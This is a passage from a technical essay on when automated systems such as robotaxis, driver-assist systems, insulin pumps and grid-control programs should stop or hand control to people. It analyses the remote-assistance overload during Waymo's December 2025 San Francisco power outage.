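| Stop in the lane | 0.1% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Hard shoulder, 200 metres ahead | 1% | 2% | 3% | 31% |
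| Next exit, 2 kilometres ahead | 6% | 0.2% | 6% | 60% |

The ranking of stopping places has to account for what has failed in the car as well as where the car is. The shoulder is best if the car can still steer, and otherwise it is best to stop in the lane. A fixed ranking that always put the quietest place first would select the exit in both cases.

Real figures for such a table are hard to obtain. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes measuring "transferability", the probability that a car switches to its fallback without creating new hazards and within the time it can tolerate the fault. Testers would record where the car stopped and how long it took to detect the fault, start the manoeuvre and reach its final state. Each success rate would apply only to a stated type of road, fault, scene and manoeuvre.

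These conditions matter because an overall success rate can hide frequent failures in some of them. A car that succeeds in all 900 tests on city streets and in 80 of 100 on motorways has an overall success rate of 98 per cent, but it fails one motorway attempt in five. The time limit alone can also determine the choice. If a fault becomes dangerous after two seconds, the car cannot rely on a manoeuvre that takes fifteen, however good the stopping place.

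Another approach is to train one policy to do the task as well as possible and others to complete it in a different way. In *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022) test this approach on a left turn across oncoming traffic, where a car can either speed up and pass in front of the other vehicles or slow down and pass between them.

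Each additional policy receives the ordinary reward minus a penalty of

α / (*M* + δ)

where *M* is the distance between its path and that of an earlier policy, α sets the size of the penalty and δ is a small number that keeps it finite. With α = 1 and δ = 0.1, a policy that copies the earlier path exactly loses 10 points, while one at a distance of 0.9 loses only 1. The extra policies must also score nearly as well as the best one, so that being different is not enough. If fog or a parked lorry then spoils one route, another may still work.

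Alternative learned policies could make stopping less necessary, but they don't replace a stop. They have no proof of safety, and something has to detect which of them still work in the new conditions. A change that affects every route, such as ice across the whole junction, could make them all fail.

The third remedy is to plan ahead so that a safe stopping place is always within reach. This extends the recoverable set, and the Simplex design that stores a complete safe plan before each step already works this way. At a railway crossing, the car would wait until there was room on the far side before driving on to the tracks. A queue of traffic could then no longer strand it on the crossing, although a fault there still could.

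The same check can apply to whole stretches of road. Suppose that after a sensor fault a car can drive safely for another 60 seconds at 10 m/s, which is enough to cover 600 metres. It should not enter a 1.5-kilometre bridge that has no shoulder unless a backup sensor gives it at least 150 seconds. Avoiding the bridge may mean a long detour, but waiting to act until the sensor fails on the bridge leaves the car with only bad options.

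Waymo's interim response to the flood recall applied this principle to its whole fleet. It used weather-based restrictions and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding. The cars therefore don't have to estimate the depth of the water, but this also rules out some trips that would have been safe.

### The defence of a simple stop

Defenders of a simple stop can argue that a car should usually stop, even if stopping is sometimes the wrong choice. Other drivers understand a car that brakes in a straight line with its hazard lights on. Stopping this way needs few working parts, and it does not depend on the car correctly interpreting a scene that may have just confused it. The Cruise taxi did its worst damage when it moved again after stopping, and Waymo's cars would not have broken the law at the school buses if they had stayed still.

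A stop is also much easier to test than pulling over. ISO 23793-1 gives test procedures only for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. If a stop depends mainly on speed, grip and delay, testing five values of each requires 125 combinations. If pulling over adds four more variables, such as the position of cyclists and the width of the gap, testing five values of each requires 78,125.

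This argument is strong for slow vehicles on ordinary streets, where *q* is low almost everywhere, but weak on motorways and railway crossings, since even a predictable stop in front of a train is a disaster. A reasonable compromise is to make stopping the default and list a few places where the car must not stop if it can still move, such as crossings, tunnels and the exits of fire stations. The car can find these places on a map, so it doesn't have to interpret the scene correctly to apply the exceptions, and engineers can check each one in advance. After any contact with something it cannot identify, the car should stay where it is even in those places, unless a person has checked underneath or a train is coming.

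The delivery robot would need only one such exception, which is to leave the road before stopping. It is harder to plan for an ambulance coming up behind a stopped car. No map can show where that will happen, so somebody has to notice the ambulance and move the car.

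## Whether people can take over when asked

When a driverless car blocks an ambulance, a remote worker usually gets it moving, or a firefighter does if nobody answers the call. A trigger that hands control to a person works only if that person is free, replies in time and understands the problem. In the decision rule *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*, a mistaken reply raises *q*, the chance of failure under the fallback policy, and a long wait raises *c*, the cost of switching. Both *q* and *c* also depend on how many other agents are asking for help at once, which a single agent's monitor doesn't normally measure.

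### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's first account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose so sharply that staff fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

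Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller timeline. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual number. The cars wait until somebody answers, so some stood still at junctions. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

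Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car on average, that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to move it by hand. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars when it writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

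Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. The cars therefore handled most dark signals without a long stop, and a test of one car with an attentive remote worker might not have revealed a problem.

The effect on the city was still serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were on hold for most of the two hours and 36 minutes those calls lasted. At a city hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests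 had delayed both its replies to cars and the hotline, which was meant to be the backup for those replies.

Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. A suspension stops new trips, but cars already on the road may still have to cross dark junctions to return to the depot. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

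Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would explain. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking one another. If staff answer the back four cars in a line of five first, none of them can move. Mobile networks also failed during the outage, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This could have slowed some replies, although Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

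### How the queue grows

A model with made-up numbers shows how a fleet can go from no delay to gridlock. Fifty remote staff each answer two requests a minute, so they can handle 100. The fleet has 1,000 cars, and each meets a dark signal every three minutes, so the fleet meets about 333 a minute. If the cars ask for confirmation at 10 per cent of dark signals, staff receive about 33 requests a minute and easily keep up. If the cars ask at 50 per cent, staff receive about 167 a minute and the backlog grows by about 67 a minute.

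The backlog grows more slowly as more cars wait, because a waiting car can't reach another signal. It levels off when the moving cars produce 100 requests a minute. At a 50 per cent asking rate, each moving car asks once every six minutes, so 600 moving cars produce 100 requests a minute and the other 400 are waiting. With 100 replies a minute, each waiting car waits four minutes.

| Share of dark signals at which cars ask | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for a reply |
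|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 17 | 30 seconds |
| 50% | 167 | 400 | 4 minutes |
| 100% | 333 | 700 | 7 minutes |

The change is abrupt because little happens until requests reach the staff's capacity, which in this model is at an asking rate of 30 per cent. A designer who watched the system at 10 and 20 per cent would see no sign of trouble. The model is also too optimistic, because it leaves out cars that block one another and requests that take longer to answer in heavy traffic.

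Staffing plans that work on ordinary days don't protect against a surge in requests for help. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs a remote worker 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average, 10 cars need help at once, and more than 20 need it less than 0.2 per cent of the time, so 20 staff are nearly always enough. But a power cut can make hundreds of cars need help at once, and the calculation no longer applies because the requests aren't independent.

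In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says it plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Replies take "a matter of seconds" on average, and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the issue before anyone answers. But at a traffic light that is out, a car that has requested help waits for the reply, so a surge of these requests takes up far more staff time than the usual mix.

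Rare long waits also barely change an average. If a company answers a million requests in 5 seconds each and another 2,000 in four minutes each, its average wait is about 5.5 seconds.

A prompt reply can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo designs its cars to reject unsafe advice, but this one followed it. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders can't estimate how close any fleet is to its limit.

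### Telling the cars about the outage

Waymo has changed when its cars ask for help, as well as its staffing. It wrote that it set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. An alert also warns staff when these requests suddenly increase.

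Information about a blackout can help a car interpret an unlit traffic light with more certainty. If the car's camera detects no lit lamp, either the light has no power or the camera has missed a lamp that is on. When one light in 1,000 is without power, as on an ordinary day, and the camera misses one lit lamp in 1,000, the two explanations are about equally likely, and the car has good reason to request help. In a region where 90 per cent of lights are without power, the chance that this one has no power is 99.99 per cent, so the car needs to request help less often under the same safety standard.

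A junction can still be unsafe when a car is sure that the light is dark. Traffic is more disorderly in a blackout, and police officers directed it by hand at some San Francisco junctions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Nothing connects that fault to the outage update, but a remote worker's confirmation might prevent that kind of mistake.

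The update also helps only with power cuts. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that a storm flooded streets in the city on 18 November 2026, and several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused the service again. Designers can prepare context for one shared cause at a time, but a fleet also needs some protection against causes nobody has prepared for.

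### Drivers who have to take back the wheel

When a car has a driver on board, it doesn't have to queue for help, but the driver needs time to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand" asking the driver to resume control and switches off any film or game on the car's own displays. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition.

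The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as the car's motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. The system can warn the driver of a planned event as far in advance as needed, but the warning time for an unplanned one depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect the problem.

Suppose the car's sensors detect an obstacle 200 metres ahead, and the car can brake at 5 m/s², the rate the regulation uses to define an imminent collision. At 60 km/h, the limit in the regulation's original version, the car needs 28 metres to stop, so the driver has about 10 seconds to take over before the car must brake. At 130 km/h it needs 130 metres, which leaves the driver less than 2 seconds.

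Few people could put down a phone, look up and work out what is wrong in 2 seconds, so the regulation doesn't rely on the driver in an emergency. While active, the system has to manage every situation, including failures, and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. The driver is a fallback for problems that develop slowly, and if the driver doesn't take over, the car carries out a manoeuvre by itself.

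The right warning length depends more on slow drivers than on typical ones. If a typical driver needs 5 seconds to take over but one in 20 needs more than 12, a 10-second warning will still leave at least one handover in 20 to the minimum risk manoeuvre. Even a driver who takes the wheel in time may not yet understand the traffic. Engineers call this being out of the loop. A person who has stopped following events has to find out what and where the problem is before doing anything useful about it.

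### Insulin pumps that return control to the user

Automated insulin pumps provide data on people who repeatedly take over from a machine over months. These pumps are called "hybrid" because they adjust the background supply of insulin automatically, but the user must enter a dose for each meal. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* dates the first one on the market, the MiniMed 670G, to 2016. When a pump leaves automatic mode, the user has to manage the background insulin too.

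*10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* studied children and adolescents who had previously injected their insulin. Their pumps left automatic mode an average of 8.4 times a week during the first two weeks and 4.2 times a week by the third month. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, which probably followed the same children, found that the rate then stayed stable and that the pumps were in automatic mode more than 85 per cent of the time.

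Even 4.2 exits a week is a lot of work for a family. If exits are spread evenly over the day, a child who sleeps eight hours a night will have 1.4 a week while asleep, and a parent may have to get up to deal with them. In the first two weeks, the nighttime figure is 2.8 a week.

Some users stop using the automation. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 young people, of whom six gave up automatic mode within six months and four more later (14 per cent in total). The average share of time spent in automatic mode fell from 78 per cent after four weeks to 63 per cent after six months. Those who gave up had started with similar blood-sugar control to those who continued, so poorer control at the outset doesn't explain the difference. Exits from automatic mode may have worn people out, but these figures can't establish that.

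Estimates of how many people stop are also uncertain because some stop sending data without confirming that they have stopped using the system. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, which followed users of a free, open-source system, 77 of 558 participants (14 per cent) stopped sending data within six months. Only 15 of them (3 per cent of all participants) confirmed that they had stopped using the system, so the true share is between 3 and 14 per cent.

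Newer insulin pumps interrupt their users less. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, the MiniMed 780G has fewer alarms than the 670G and is simpler to use. In *Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life*, 28 young patients with a 780G were in automatic mode 99.82 per cent of the time two days after switching to it. Two days is too soon to show whether they kept using it, but the result suggests that better engineering can remove many handovers that looked necessary in older designs.

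A cautious trigger is less useful if it makes users give up on the system. A pump that returns control at the slightest doubt may be safer on each occasion, but it no longer protects users if the interruptions drive them back to manual control. A remote worker at a robotaxi company can't switch off the requests, but can start approving them without looking.

### Alarms on a limited budget

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, built this limit on attention into a contest for programs that run a simulated power grid. Every five minutes, a program can switch lines or change how much each power station produces. About once a day, an opponent disconnects a line. If the grid fails to meet demand anywhere, the run ends in a blackout. A program that has low confidence in its own actions can raise an alarm to a simulated operator and name which of three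 areas is in trouble.

Each alarm uses one unit of an attention budget, which holds at most three units and regains 1.5 a day while the program raises no alarms. A program that has used all three has to wait 16 hours before it can raise another. Unlike the quotas described earlier, which limit the share of steps at which a robot may call for help, this budget lets a program save up alarms in quiet periods and use them in a crisis.

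An alarm counts only if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. A later one gives the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one isn't specific enough. A valid alarm *t* minutes ahead earns

100 × (1 − ((35 − *t*)/25)²)

points, less a third if it names the wrong area. The best time is therefore 35 minutes ahead, and an alarm 20 minutes ahead earns 64 points, or 43 with the wrong area. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its published scores fit only with it.) A blackout without a valid alarm loses 200 points, and a run with no blackout earns 100.

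The two best programs each avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 week-long runs. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Judging by the scores, eight of those nine alarms named the wrong area, so an operator would have looked in the wrong place first. In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the closest alarm came only 10 minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had cut a high-voltage line.

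In the seventh, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes ahead and then ran out of budget. It tended to react to every overload and had too little budget for another alarm 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for the winner. The winner first searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve the overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none.

Marot and colleagues also tested a simple fixed trigger, which raised an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. They combined it with two programs on 24 month-long runs, all of which ended in a blackout. The trigger gave a valid warning in 14 runs with a program that took no action, but in only 10 with a more capable program. The capable program could correct many of the overloads, so the trigger wasted its alarm budget on problems that were about to disappear, and the remaining blackouts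 were harder to foresee. A more elaborate rule, which also simulated the loss of a further line, raised the figures to 21 and 13.

A trigger that suits one learned policy can therefore work less well after that policy improves. The contest doesn't show whether a person could have used the warnings, because it represented the operator's attention only as a number and nobody took over the grid. The 35 minutes were the organisers' estimate of the time an operator would need.

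### Thresholds that allow for load

In the earlier example of a busy operator, raising *c* from 2 to 10 moved the threshold for calling from 3 to 11 per cent. A queue can raise the threshold in the same way. Suppose a car's request for confirmation adds 2 to *c* for staff time, plus 2 for every minute the car blocks a junction. Then *c* is 2 if staff reply immediately and 10 with the four-minute wait from the queue example. A car with a 5 per cent risk should therefore ask on an ordinary evening but not during the outage.

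With a fixed threshold of 3 per cent, every car decides correctly on the ordinary evening, but much of the fleet decides wrongly in the outage. Each request also lengthens the wait for the cars behind it, so cars that consider only their own wait will still ask too often. The fleet operator therefore has to set the threshold for all of them together. The threshold should change gradually, because if every car stopped asking when the queue passed a certain length and began again when it cleared, the staff would alternate between having too little work and too much.

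Even so, nobody would want a car to drive into a dark junction with a 10 per cent chance of a collision because the staff were busy. As with the delivery robot, the remedy is a safer place to wait. A car that pulls over before the junction and asks for help from the kerb blocks nobody. Waiting there does little harm, so the car can keep the 3 per cent threshold however long the queue is. Smith makes the related point that a car that simply pauses in a live lane until somebody helps it arguably shouldn't be classified as needing no driver.

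Software agents can often stop and wait for a person. A coding agent that waits overnight for approval usually holds up only its own task, so operator workload matters less for it than for a car. An exception is an agent that stops halfway through a change to a shared database, because this can block other users' work.

Operators can also reduce the number of separate decisions. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send nearly the same request, so staff can answer it once for the whole region, as Waymo now does. One answer can cover whether the traffic lights are dark, but staff need to keep time free for questions about particular junctions, such as whether a police officer is there.

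The fleet also needs its own trigger to restrict or suspend the service when requests approach the staff's capacity. In the queue example, about 250 cars are waiting six minutes into the surge. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests began to surge, so a person who has to notice the problem, investigate it and get permission may well be too slow.

A closed-loop test can reveal these failures only if it includes the whole fleet, a limited number of staff and a cause that affects many cars at once. The city has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and exercises to test those plans. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, argue for additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain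 size.

The same arithmetic applies to delivery robots. If one operator looks after 20 robots and each needs a minute of help an hour, the operator is busy for 20 minutes in every hour. If each robot needs four times as much help in heavy snow, the operator has 80 minutes of work an hour, so the company has to bring some robots in before the snow starts.
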